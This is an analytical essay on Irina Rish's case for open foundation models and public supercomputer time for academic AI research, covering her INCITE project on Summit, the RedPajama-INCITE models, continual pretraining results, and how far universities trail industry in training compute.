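# Irina Rish's case for open foundation models and public compute for academia

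## What Irina Rish argues

Irina Rish is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, the Quebec institute for AI research. Between 2022 and 2024 she argued that universities and nonprofit groups should train large AI models on government supercomputers and publish them, so that the most advanced AI is not concentrated in a few companies. In 2023 she also signed three public texts defending open AI models. Two were letters to the European Parliament, which was then working on the EU's AI Act, and the third was a joint statement from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Her own statements mostly agree with these texts but differ on safety. The texts contain a strong claim that openness makes AI safer, and Rish has said much less than that when speaking for herself.

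Rish came to the subject from industry. According to Heinrich's *AI*, a 2020 university profile, she grew up in Samarkand, took a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 1999 and spent the next twenty years at IBM's research centre in New York State before moving to Montréal in autumn 2019. A year later she won a Canada Excellence Research Chair, with 34 million dollars over seven years, including ten million from the federal government. Her lab, named CERC-AAI after the chair, has run workshops on large-scale AI since October 2021. CERC-AAI Lab's *The 6th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) was subtitled "Scaling, Alignment & Open-Source AI". Mila's profile page, *Irina Rish*, lists her as co-founder and CSO of Nolano.ai, a startup that works on making AI models smaller and faster. By late 2026 the lab's website described her as an adviser to Nolano.ai, 42.com in finance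 and MUUTAA in healthcare supply chains.

### Foundation models, compute and openness

Researchers at Stanford coined the term *foundation model* in August 2021 for a large model that its developers train once on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to many tasks. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. It was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, but users could get it to do quite different jobs by showing it a few examples. Rish extends the building metaphor to say that someone still has to build on the foundation, which includes training the model on human preferences so that it behaves acceptably.

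Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a foundation model. People usually count it in chips and hours, and the chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs).

Scaling laws connect the two. They are measured regularities in how a model's error falls as its developers add compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The simplest form is a power law,

$$L(x) = a\,x^{-b}$$

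where $L$ is the error on data the model has not seen, $x$ is the quantity that grows, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log a - b \log x$, which is a straight line, and researchers can extend a straight line to sizes that nobody has built yet. The price of moving along it is steep. With $b = 0.05$, a round figure for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

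In *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*, a set of slides from about mid-2023, Rish traces scaling laws to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, who fitted a power law to the amount of training data. Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues extended it to model size in 2019, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues added compute in 2020. Rish credits the 2020 paper with bringing the subject into the mainstream.

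A model's weights are the parameter values produced by training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weights model publishes them for anyone to download. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, but Rish and her lab use the term more loosely. CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects*, a page about the lab's models, lists Llama 2 among the results of "AI democratization via open-source", although Meta published that model's weights and not its training data. The difference matters to researchers because weights are enough to adapt a finished model or probe its behaviour, but finding out how a behaviour arose requires the training data and, preferably, snapshots of the model saved during training.

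### From scale to public supercomputers

Rish made her case most fully in *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, a keynote she gave in April 2024 at a conference of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. She started from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Machine learning outperformed hand-written rules, and networks that learned their own features for speech and images outperformed those that used hand-designed ones. Rish saw GPT-3 as another example, since its architecture was much the same as GPT-2's and the big change was its size. She told academics that a clever method that does not scale may get a paper accepted this year, but nobody will be using it in ten years.

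Rish thinks the way a system scales matters as well as its size, although her students printed a T-shirt with the slogan "Scale is all you need". She pointed out that elephants and whales may well have more neurons than people. She also allowed that scaling laws might "hit some wall".

The next step in Rish's argument is that researchers who want to understand large models have to work with them. She did not state this as a formal premise, but her examples all support it. Convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual system, beat the more generic vision transformers when there is little data and lose to them when there is a lot, so a small-scale comparison can favor the architecture that does worse at large scale. GPT-3's smaller versions could not do arithmetic. At a certain size the model began to manage simple sums, and at larger sizes harder ones, which researchers confined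 to small models would have missed.

Rish's own field poses a difficulty for this argument, because if scaling laws work, a small lab can train small models, fit the curve and predict what a large one would do. With Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta and David Krueger, Rish co-wrote a 2023 conference paper on "broken" neural scaling laws, which join several straight segments smoothly so that one formula can follow bends and reversals. In her slides, she reports accurate extrapolation to scales more than ten times beyond the fitted data. She was more guarded about sudden jumps in the 2024 keynote, saying that the formula could capture one, but in a case with almost no noise and plenty of data points. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form. A lab with modest compute can learn a lot about smooth trends, but it is badly placed to foresee abrupt changes, and somebody has to train the large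 model to check the forecast.

Few organizations other than companies can afford the compute to train foundation models. In the abstract for a May 2023 talk (Flatiron Institute, 2023), Rish called these models a "new challenge" for academic and nonprofit research. In her slides from the same period, she quoted Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who expected most of the benefits to go to "whoever has the biggest computer", and added that the gap in compute between the AI companies and everyone else kept widening.

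In the keynote, Rish illustrated the gap with a conversation from one of her scaling workshops. She was talking to Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling-law paper and recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic. She mentioned that there might be a chance to apply for time on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with about forty thousand GPUs, and asked whether he would like to join the bid. As Rish retold it, he declined, saying, "I don't need your forty thousand GPUs. We have some." She added that most academics at the time would have thought it wonderful to have a few GPUs.

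The story is weak evidence because it is one person's recollection, told for a laugh years later, and gives no figure beyond "some". Kaplan may also have had other reasons for not wanting to share a government machine. But the story does illustrate how differently the two sides saw the same offer. Rish suspected that many colleagues dismissed scaling research partly, perhaps subconsciously, because they lacked the means to do it.

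Her remedy was for AI researchers to apply for time on government supercomputers, as physicists and other scientists had done for years. Most AI researchers had not known they could. "We just needed to apply," she said. Her group applied and won time on Summit, an older Oak Ridge machine, through the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme. This advice concerns machines that already exist. She also wrote in her slides that access to large computers would greatly help open research worldwide, and said in the keynote that she hoped more compute was coming, but the explicit demand that governments build new facilities for AI is in one of the letters she signed.

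A listener asked whether citizens could pool their own GPUs instead. Rish was interested but doubted that simply splitting a model across them would work, because training passes error signals back through the whole model and the connections between distant machines are too slow. She thought designs that divide a model into semi-independent "experts" might avoid this problem. Hospitals also have reason to want distributed training, because they cannot send patient data to a central site. At the time, though, her projects depended on large machines.

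The last step is to share the resulting models, partly because this saves resources. After her group and its partners had trained models from scratch on Summit, Rish decided that this was enough, and that open-source developers should build on each other's models through continual pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new data. Her example was Gato, a single Google DeepMind model that handles text, images and games. Adding another game or language should not require retraining from scratch on all the old and new data. A model tends to forget old material as it learns new material, and her lab has worked on ways to limit the loss. This approach depends on open models, because nobody outside the developing company can continue training a model whose weights are private.

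### What she means by democratising AI

When the INCITE award was announced in 2022, Rish called it a step towards "democratising artificial intelligence" and towards showing that universities and open-source communities "can compete in this field". She promised that her team would make everything public, because "science is for everyone". Her comments appeared in a university news item that survives in India Education Diary's reprint, *Université de Montréal’s Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*.

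The word covers several aims. On the website of her INCITE project, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, it means giving the wider research community access to large models. In the mid-2023 slides, it means keeping the most advanced technology from accumulating in "a small set of large companies". Neither use has much to do with voting or with public control over what the models do. Achieving the first aim also does not guarantee the second. A university team could give every researcher in the world a useful mid-sized model without changing the concentration of power at the frontier.

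By April 2024 she sounded less sure about competing. A questioner at the keynote asked how society should decide whether to spend a trillion dollars on training one model. Rish answered that the job of academics and open-source developers was to make "pretty good medium sized models" and show what is possible at that scale. She took some comfort from newer scaling results, which showed that smaller models trained on more data could do as well as larger ones. But a company with enough money could scale up the same recipe and get a better model. "I don't know how to successfully compete with OpenAI yet," she said.

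That admission points to a weakness in the argument. If general methods plus scale beat everything else, then whoever has the most compute wins, and publishing a method helps its richest user most. Public machines let academics take part but don't change who is ahead. The argument is stronger if the aim is to have enough compute to study large models independently, which takes much less than parity. Some of what Rish says fits that reading, but she claims more in her 2022 statement.

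Rish's recorded position on open models and public compute dates from 2022 to 2024. The published description of *AI & Scale* (2025), a talk she gave to the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, covers the history of scaling, more efficient training and brain-inspired alternatives to today's networks. Its only reference to openness is in the speaker note, which mentions her recent release of a set of open-source compressed models. Her lab's late-2026 biography lists the open-source projects she has led but contains no argument based on them.

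### The three texts she signed in 2023

LAION, a German nonprofit that builds open datasets and models and was a partner in Rish's INCITE project, organised both letters to the European Parliament. Rish is listed among the supporters of each, so the wording is LAION's and her signature shows general agreement. That makes the letters weaker evidence of her views than anything she said on stage.

LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, from April 2023, responded to a draft of the AI Act that would have placed new duties on the makers of foundation models. LAION used "open-source" in the strict sense, with data and training code included, and gave three reasons to protect such work. The first was safety, because outsiders who can see the data, the model and the way it was made can audit it, find its risks and prepare countermeasures. The second was competition, since smaller European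 firms could build on open models instead of depending on a handful of large suppliers. The third was security, by which LAION meant only that an organisation can adapt an open model on its own premises without passing confidential data to a company. This argument does not address misuse of the model by criminals.

LAION then made three requests. The Act should give open-source developers a realistic way to comply, where appropriate by exempting them from rules meant for closed services. Its requirements should be proportional to risk, so that a small specialised model would not automatically count as high-risk. And the EU should set up large public supercomputing facilities where researchers could study open foundation models, which LAION was also demanding in a separate petition. This last request includes the most cautious passage in any of the three texts, which says that the systems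 a broad scientific consensus identifies as the highest-risk should be tested in isolation, in a "sandbox environment with robust security controls". LAION did not say what should happen to a system that failed, but the proposal makes little sense unless some models need examination before anyone publishes them.

The link between public compute and safety is most direct in the letter, where public machines are also places for supervised testing of dangerous systems. Rish's own statements present them chiefly as a way for researchers to take part. Safety testing is a different reason to spend the money, and it might appeal to a government with no particular interest in academic competitiveness.

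By the autumn, LAION had dropped its caution. *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), a post of 21 September, introduced LAION's second letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*. Here LAION described open-source models as "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts", arguing that a larger community can find and fix their flaws. Its evidence was an analogy with the Linux operating system. LAION's other arguments are stronger. Other scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model, publishing a model saves the energy that rivals would spend on training the same thing again, and a small firm can afford to fine-tune a model it could not afford to train. LAION wanted the EU to encourage companies to publish their base models while keeping specialised versions for sale, and to regulate applications more than the underlying models. It did not mention public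 supercomputers or the sandbox here.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, also from 2023, has 1,821 signatures, with Rish's fortieth on the list. It begins by conceding, as LAION did not, that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped ones can deploy them badly. The signatories argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer. They wanted investment in openness to support independent research into harms, public accountability, and lower barriers for new developers. They also said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so a person could sign the statement and still think that some weights should stay private.

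### Openness and safety research in her own words

Rish has said repeatedly that she wants AI to be safe. Her project website lists AI safety and alignment with human values as goals, and her slides connect open research with "a collaborative, collective solution" to making AI beneficial. These are statements of purpose. She comes closest to the letters' claim on the project website, where she wrote that public models would let researchers investigate "both strengths and weaknesses" of large multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. This claim about who can examine the models is more modest than LAION's claim that open models are inherently safer, and it would be true even if publishing the weights also helped people who mean harm.

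Her technical work suggests a more specific reason for access, though she did not present it as a case for openness. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a talk at an alignment workshop in December 2023, Rish said that safety and capabilities research should go together, and described two ways of predicting what a model will do as it grows. A researcher using the closed-box method can only extrapolate from the system's past performance, while one using the open-box method can also watch the internal dynamics of training. In *Scaling Laws and Emergent Behaviors in Foundation Models*, the abstract of a March 2024 physics talk, she tied both methods to safety, since they might give warning of sudden changes in behaviour.

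Her example of the open-box method is grokking, in which a model suddenly masters a task during training after failing at it for a long time. On an arithmetic task, her group found that the error oscillated rapidly beforehand in the runs that grokked, but not in the others. In the April 2024 keynote, she called this work in progress, so far only a workshop paper. If the pattern held for large models, outsiders would need the training record to check for this early sign of grokking, and developers who publish only the finished weights don't provide it.

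## The INCITE project on the Summit supercomputer

Rish's project on Summit is the most practical test of her argument. In 2023 her group and its partners used a large block of time on a public supercomputer to train and publish language models with up to about ten billion parameters. They showed that a loose team of academics, volunteers and a startup could do this, even on ageing hardware. They produced little safety research, although safety was one of their goals.

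### Winning the time

The US Department of Energy set up INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) in 2003, and researchers anywhere in the world can apply. Over four months, panels of scientists judge the proposals in each discipline, while staff at the computing centres check whether the applicants' code is ready and can use many processors at once. A committee then awards 60 per cent of the available time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories.

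For 2023, the INCITE committee received 97 proposals requesting more than 102 million node-hours, and 56 projects won time, according to *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects* (2022), an announcement from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which ran Summit. That is a success rate of 58 per cent, slightly higher than the "half" reported in the university news item in India Education Diary.

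The INCITE (2024) fact sheets on the 2023 winners list Rish as principal investigator with 990,000 node-hours on Summit. A node-hour is one hour's use of one node, or unit, of the machine. The award was large even by the programme's standards. A Fermilab particle physics team and a Stanford engineer studying how fluids mix each received a million Summit node-hours.

Rish had two co-investigators. Stella Biderman was a master's student and the chief scientist of EleutherAI, a grassroots collective that trains open language models. Jenia Jitsev worked at the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany and was a founder of LAION. *INCITE Project* also names the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research as partners in the original bid. In *INCITE 2023 Award*, a social-media post announcing the result, Biderman also thanked a contributor from Stability AI, so companies were involved from the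 start.

The team proposed to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and measure how they improved with size. It would then extend them to many kinds of data beyond text and images, enable them to keep learning, and apply them to healthcare and brain imaging. It promised to publish the results. The fact sheet and the team's notice of 14 November 2022, *Our international collaboration won the DOE INCITE award*, both include "ensuring AI Safety and alignment with human values" in the overall goal, but neither describes an experiment on safety or alignment.

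### What the award could buy

Each Summit node had six Nvidia V100 GPUs, so the award of 990,000 node-hours came to 5.94 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to running 678 GPUs, or about 2.5 per cent of the machine, continuously for all of 2023.

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations, $C$, in a training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, $C$ is about $4.1 \times 10^{22}$.

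If a V100 can perform at most 125 trillion half-precision operations a second and the training run achieves 30 per cent of that, each GPU performs $1.35 \times 10^{17}$ operations an hour. The run then takes about 307,000 GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of the award. At 10 per cent utilisation, the share rises to about 15 per cent.

The lower efficiency is plausible. At 30 per cent, training the seven-billion-parameter model on the team's 3,072 GPUs would have taken a little over four days. But the model had been trained on 800 billion tokens by 5 May 2023, and the finished version came out on 6 June. Some of that month was presumably spent waiting for the machine, fine-tuning and testing, so the dates don't establish the efficiency, but 5 per cent is probably a little low.

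The same rule suggests that a later study of continual pretraining used more compute than the project's best-known model. The study included five models of 9.6 billion parameters, trained on a combined 1.8 trillion tokens. That is about $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations, two and a half times as many as for the seven-billion-parameter model. Together with a three-billion-parameter model, these runs would have used about a fifth of the award at 30 per cent utilisation and about three fifths at 10 per cent, not counting tests, failures and small experiments.

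### RedPajama-INCITE

In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA models were the strongest small language models that outsiders could study. Meta described each source of training data in about a paragraph but did not publish the data. Together AI, a US company that rents out computing for AI, worked with Stanford, ETH Zurich, the startup Ontocord and others to recreate the data openly in a project called RedPajama. Rish's team then used Summit to train models on the recreated data.

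*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which Rish co-wrote, describes a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Nearly three quarters came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from another web collection, computer code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team had to guess at several steps because Meta had not said, for example, which snapshots of the web it used or given details of the classifier that filtered out poor pages. The team removed one collection of books because of copyright problems.

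Summit's IBM processors used an instruction set that current versions of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, did not support, so members of the team had to compile PyTorch themselves. Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI adapted the rest of the training code. The connections between nodes were slow, and using more nodes would have meant processing more text at each step, which would have hurt learning. The team settled on 512 nodes (3,072 GPUs) for the seven-billion-parameter model and half as many for the three-billion-parameter one.

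The GPUs were the more serious limit. By then, developers usually trained large models in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which covers a very wide range of values. V100s could only use the older fp16, in which very small values round to zero. The team scaled up the error signal during training to avoid this, but it also had to update the model in smaller steps than Meta had, which Weber and colleagues think may have affected the result.

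The scores are now only of historical interest. The main benchmark was HELM, a set of tests from Stanford. Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) reports that the three-billion-parameter model averaged 0.406, against 0.377 for EleutherAI's similar-sized Pythia and 0.357 for its older GPT-Neo. RedPajama-INCITE shared Pythia's architecture but was trained on 800 billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, so the gain came mainly from the data. (CERC-AAI Lab gives one trillion tokens for both RedPajama-INCITE models, but Weber and colleagues and Together AI give 800 billion for the smaller one.) A version fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 0.453, just short of the 0.465 scored by LLaMA's seven-billion-parameter model, which had no such tuning.

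The larger model was less successful. Before fine-tuning, it scored about four points below LLaMA-7B and one point below Falcon-7B, another open model. It fell behind only on tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the others when it had to write out an answer. Weber and colleagues suspect that both fp16 and differences from Meta's data contributed to the gap. They did not train a second model in bf16 on the same data, so it is unknown how much of the gap was due to Summit.

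Fine-tuning reversed the order. The instruction-tuned model beat LLaMA-7B, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B by two to eight points. Before tuning it, the team had removed 137 tasks that overlapped with the HELM questions. The comparison with LLaMA still favors the tuned model, because LLaMA was untuned, but the model also beat the tuned versions of Falcon and MPT. CERC-AAI Lab's claim that the tuned model was the best of its size at release is therefore fairly well supported.

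The models were also open-source in the strict sense. According to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023), the team released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and published the data, the scripts that produced it and ten snapshots of the larger model taken during its training. Rish's open-box method of studying models requires this kind of record, but this one is sparse. If the snapshots were evenly spaced, they were 100 billion tokens apart, much too far to show the rapid oscillations that her group had seen before grokking.

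Rish had hoped to show that universities and open-source communities could compete. RedPajama-INCITE supports a narrower claim, because the recipe came from Meta and a company led the work on the data and the fine-tuning. The public contribution was the pretraining compute and the skill to get the training working on Summit. The dataset has probably mattered more than the models. Developers used it in training OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and commercial models from Snowflake and Salesforce. Assembling the dataset didn't require Summit, but training on Summit showed early on that the data was good enough.

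### Updating a model without starting again

The second big piece of work tested continual pretraining. It was closer to Rish's own research, and her students and colleagues led it. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English dataset from 2020. They continued training on either SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of the RedPajama data that was a mild change from the Pile, or 200 billion tokens of German web text, which was a bigger change. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch on the old and new data together.

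The first problem is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of training and then lower it along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{min} + \frac{\eta_{max}-\eta_{min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-t_0}{t_{end}-t_0}\right)\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ falls from $\eta_{max}$ at step $t_0$, when the warm-up ends, to $\eta_{min}$ at the last step, $t_{end}$. In this study the minimum was a tenth of the maximum. Training therefore ends at a very low learning rate, and the model adapts poorly if training continues at that rate. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate back to its old maximum and lowered it again, which they call rewarming and re-decaying. How gradually they raised it made little difference in the end.

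Rewarming helps the model learn the new data but makes it forget more of the old. To counter this, the researchers used replay, mixing some of the old data into the new. To keep the comparison fair, they removed one new token for every old token they added, so replay used no extra compute. The results below show the final error on text held back from training, where lower is better.

| Model and training | Error on old data (Pile) | Error on new data | Average |
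|---|---|---|---|
| **405 million parameters, Pile then SlimPajama** | | | |
| No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| **405 million parameters, Pile then German** | | | |
| No replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| **9.6 billion parameters, Pile then SlimPajama** | | | |
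| No replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the updated models matched full retraining or came within 0.02 of it in all three settings. The update to SlimPajama took half the compute of starting again, and the German one took 40 per cent. The larger updated model averaged 47.7 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 48.0 for the retrained one. The gap was wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the updated model got 29 per cent and the retrained one 38. Guessing would get about 25. The researchers attributed this to the limited amount of training data and pointed to a later group that had used their techniques without doing worse on MMLU.

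They ran each experiment only once because of the compute required, and mostly tested a single update, whereas a community that kept building on one model would need many updates. They did not have enough compute for models of 100 billion parameters. On the assumptions above, repeating the five large runs at that size would take about eight million GPU-hours, more than the whole INCITE award.

Replay requires access to the old training data, which the developers of many open-weights models keep private. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model itself might generate a substitute, but they leave that for future work. Rish's plan for open-source developers to build on each other's models therefore works best with models that are open-source in the strict sense, such as RedPajama-INCITE.

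Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also used a combination of these techniques, with 30 per cent replay, to train one of its models on another six trillion tokens. That is about six times as much text as the larger RedPajama-INCITE model was trained on. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but it does little to narrow the gap between companies and universities.

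### Images, time series and safety

CERC-AAI Lab lists three other lines of work under the INCITE grant, including the Robin models and Lag-Llama. The Robin models take an image and text and reply in text. The team built them by joining existing language models, such as Pythia and Mistral, to existing image encoders. Lag-Llama forecasts time series, or sequences of measurements over time, and its developers called it the first open-source foundation model for that job. The proposal had promised models that could handle many kinds of data. Robin and Lag-Llama came closer to that than RedPajama-INCITE did, but each covers only a small part of the range.

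The remaining line of work, on aligning vision-language models, is the only one explicitly about safety or ethics. The lab lists two papers for it but has "TBA" where the other projects have a summary. Alexis Roger, Esma Aïmeur and Rish presented *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems* at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy. The other paper, about using examples and fine-tuning to align an earlier model, MAGMA, grew out of a student project in Rish's course on scaling laws in early 2022, months before the award.

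Only one workshop paper on safety clearly belongs to the award year. Safety research probably made up an even smaller share of the compute than of the papers, since fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than training from scratch. The published snapshots, including many from the continual pretraining study, would also be a contribution if safety researchers used them as tools, but the lab does not list any safety study that did.

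The proposal was mostly about scaling and useful applications, so this doesn't mean the team neglected a promise. But it weakens the idea that public compute for open models will lead to safety research by itself, and a funder who wanted that research would have to ask for it.

### After the award

Oak Ridge had planned to shut Summit down at the start of 2024 but kept it running for most of the year through a programme called SummitPLUS. OLCF divided more than 19 million hours among 108 projects and this time encouraged proposals in AI and data-intensive science, which won 26 of the awards. Rish was not among the nine recipients OLCF named in its announcement. The final shutdown was planned for November 2024 (Data Center Dynamics, *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*).

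Rish moved on to Frontier, Summit's much faster successor. The DOE Office of Science's *2024 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* (2024) describes a project with 710,000 node-hours there under ALCC, a separate Energy Department programme. Jens Glaser of Oak Ridge, who had helped the continual pretraining team with Summit, leads the project, and Rish is co-investigator. They planned to keep training image models as new data arrived, so that scientists could use them on brain scans and neutron experiments, and to publish the results. The project takes up two parts of the 2022 proposal, continual learning and scientific applications. The department's summary does not mention AI safety, which is unsurprising because the programme serves the department's own scientific work.

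In its late-2026 biography of Rish, CERC-AAI Lab credits her with "multiple ALCC awards" and describes newer research that is much more clearly about safety. Topics include how to defend AI agents against malicious instructions they encounter while working, and the risk that autonomous agents making market decisions will collude. The lab does not link either topic to its supercomputer awards. Researchers can often do such work with models others have trained, so it may depend more on access to good models than on the compute to build them.

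## Whether public compute can keep academia near the frontier

Public compute will probably not bring universities back to the frontier. The biggest known training run since Rish's INCITE award used roughly 600 times as much computation as the whole award could supply. Universities can still use public machines to train capable models whose training data and history anyone can study, which companies rarely provide.

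The best argument for spending on public compute is that academics are independent. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, argue that academics are well placed to criticise large models because they don't sell them and they advance their careers by publishing. Companies have some reason to look for faults in their own products, but customers and regulators often can't judge the risks, so companies gain little in the market from careful testing.

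Besiroglu and colleagues found some evidence that academic teams are more open than industry teams. They looked at 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 81 per cent of the all-academic teams published their code, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small and the estimate is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction.

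Another argument for openness is that it avoids repeated work. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), a post from the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind the OLMo models, estimates that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes into experiments rather than the final model. A company usually keeps what it learns from those experiments to itself, so the next team has to repeat them. Ai2 runs on grants and benefits from this argument, but Rish's collaborators had the same problem when they had to guess at steps Meta had left out of its account of LLaMA's data.

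### How far universities have fallen behind

Most of the data in Besiroglu and colleagues' study end in 2021 or 2022, so it is now a historical account of how the gap between academia and industry opened. They used a database of about 650 notable models, excluding those that were notable only because they were widely used, since companies find users more easily. They counted a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. University labs produced about 65 per cent of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry produced about 81 per cent of them.

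One of their examples, ProtT5-XXL, is awkward for Rish. It was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) by an academically led team, and its developers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It used less than 1 per cent of the compute behind industry's largest model, so access to a national laboratory had not closed the gap then either.

The researchers also examined about 1.2 million papers published between 2012 and 2021 in 25 subfields of machine learning. The share of papers by academic-only teams fell in subfields where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts. A 10 per cent rise in such words was associated with a 1.7 per cent fall in the academic-only share overall and a 2.8 per cent fall in the share within language modelling.

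This doesn't prove that a shortage of chips drove academics out. Companies may instead have moved into the subfields that looked profitable and brought their chips with them. The academic-only count also leaves out academics who join company projects, and such mixed teams have produced about a fifth of large models since 2012.

Industry's lead is larger in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Industry produced 87 (91.6 per cent), industry and academia together produced five, and academia alone produced one. The count covers models of every size, so it doesn't continue the 2024 study's series. Of the 95 models, 80 were released without their training code.

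### The INCITE award beside a frontier run

At the 30 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, each of Summit's GPUs performed about $1.35 \times 10^{17}$ operations an hour. The whole award therefore comes to

$$5.94 \times 10^{6} \times 1.35 \times 10^{17} \approx 8.0 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. At 10 per cent utilisation it would be a third of that. The table compares this with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used in AI.

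| Training run or machine time | Operations | Compared with the award |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE, 7 billion parameters | 4.1 × 10²² | one twentieth |
| Rish's whole INCITE award | 8.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights, December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| GPT-4 (closed, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 26 times |
| All of Summit for a year | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 40 times |
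| Grok 4 (closed, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 620 times |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, though Epoch marks the estimate as speculative. The leading companies no longer publish these figures, so the frontier is probably higher by now. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 620-fold gap equals about four years of growth.

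The middle of the table is more encouraging, because the final runs behind two strong Chinese models needed only five to seven times the compute in Rish's award, which a determined government could supply. But the experiments before a final run would add a lot. If they took 82 per cent of the total, as in Ai2's estimate, a project on the scale of Kimi K2.5 would need about as much compute as Summit could deliver in a year. Published records from earlier projects should reduce that total, so public labs have a practical reason to share their failures as well as their models.

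### Rish's answers

In her April 2024 keynote, Rish admitted that she did not know how to compete with OpenAI, and said that the seven-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE model had been state of the art "for a week". She was more hopeful about getting computing time. She reported that the collaboration had since won time on Frontier and through SummitPLUS, and she thought groups that kept applying had a good chance of getting some.

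The first of her three answers, good medium-sized models, has held up best. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits only careful data selection, which seems too simple, because Ai2 says it also used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the OLMo 3 family. The comparison is also limited, since it covers only several benchmarks and Grok 4 is no longer a leading model. Still, a nonprofit came close to a much larger system on some tasks, which is about as much as Rish could have hoped for.

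Rish's second answer is to build on one another's models through continual pretraining. This saves compute but doesn't help universities catch up, because companies such as DeepSeek can use the same technique with more chips.

Distributed training spreads the work across several sites but adds no chips, so a network of universities would still need hundreds of awards like Rish's to match Grok 4.

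Rish also wondered whether the scaling curves would eventually flatten, which might persuade investors that a trillion-dollar model wasn't worth the money. They have not flattened so far. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained six points a year.

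### What governments have proposed and built

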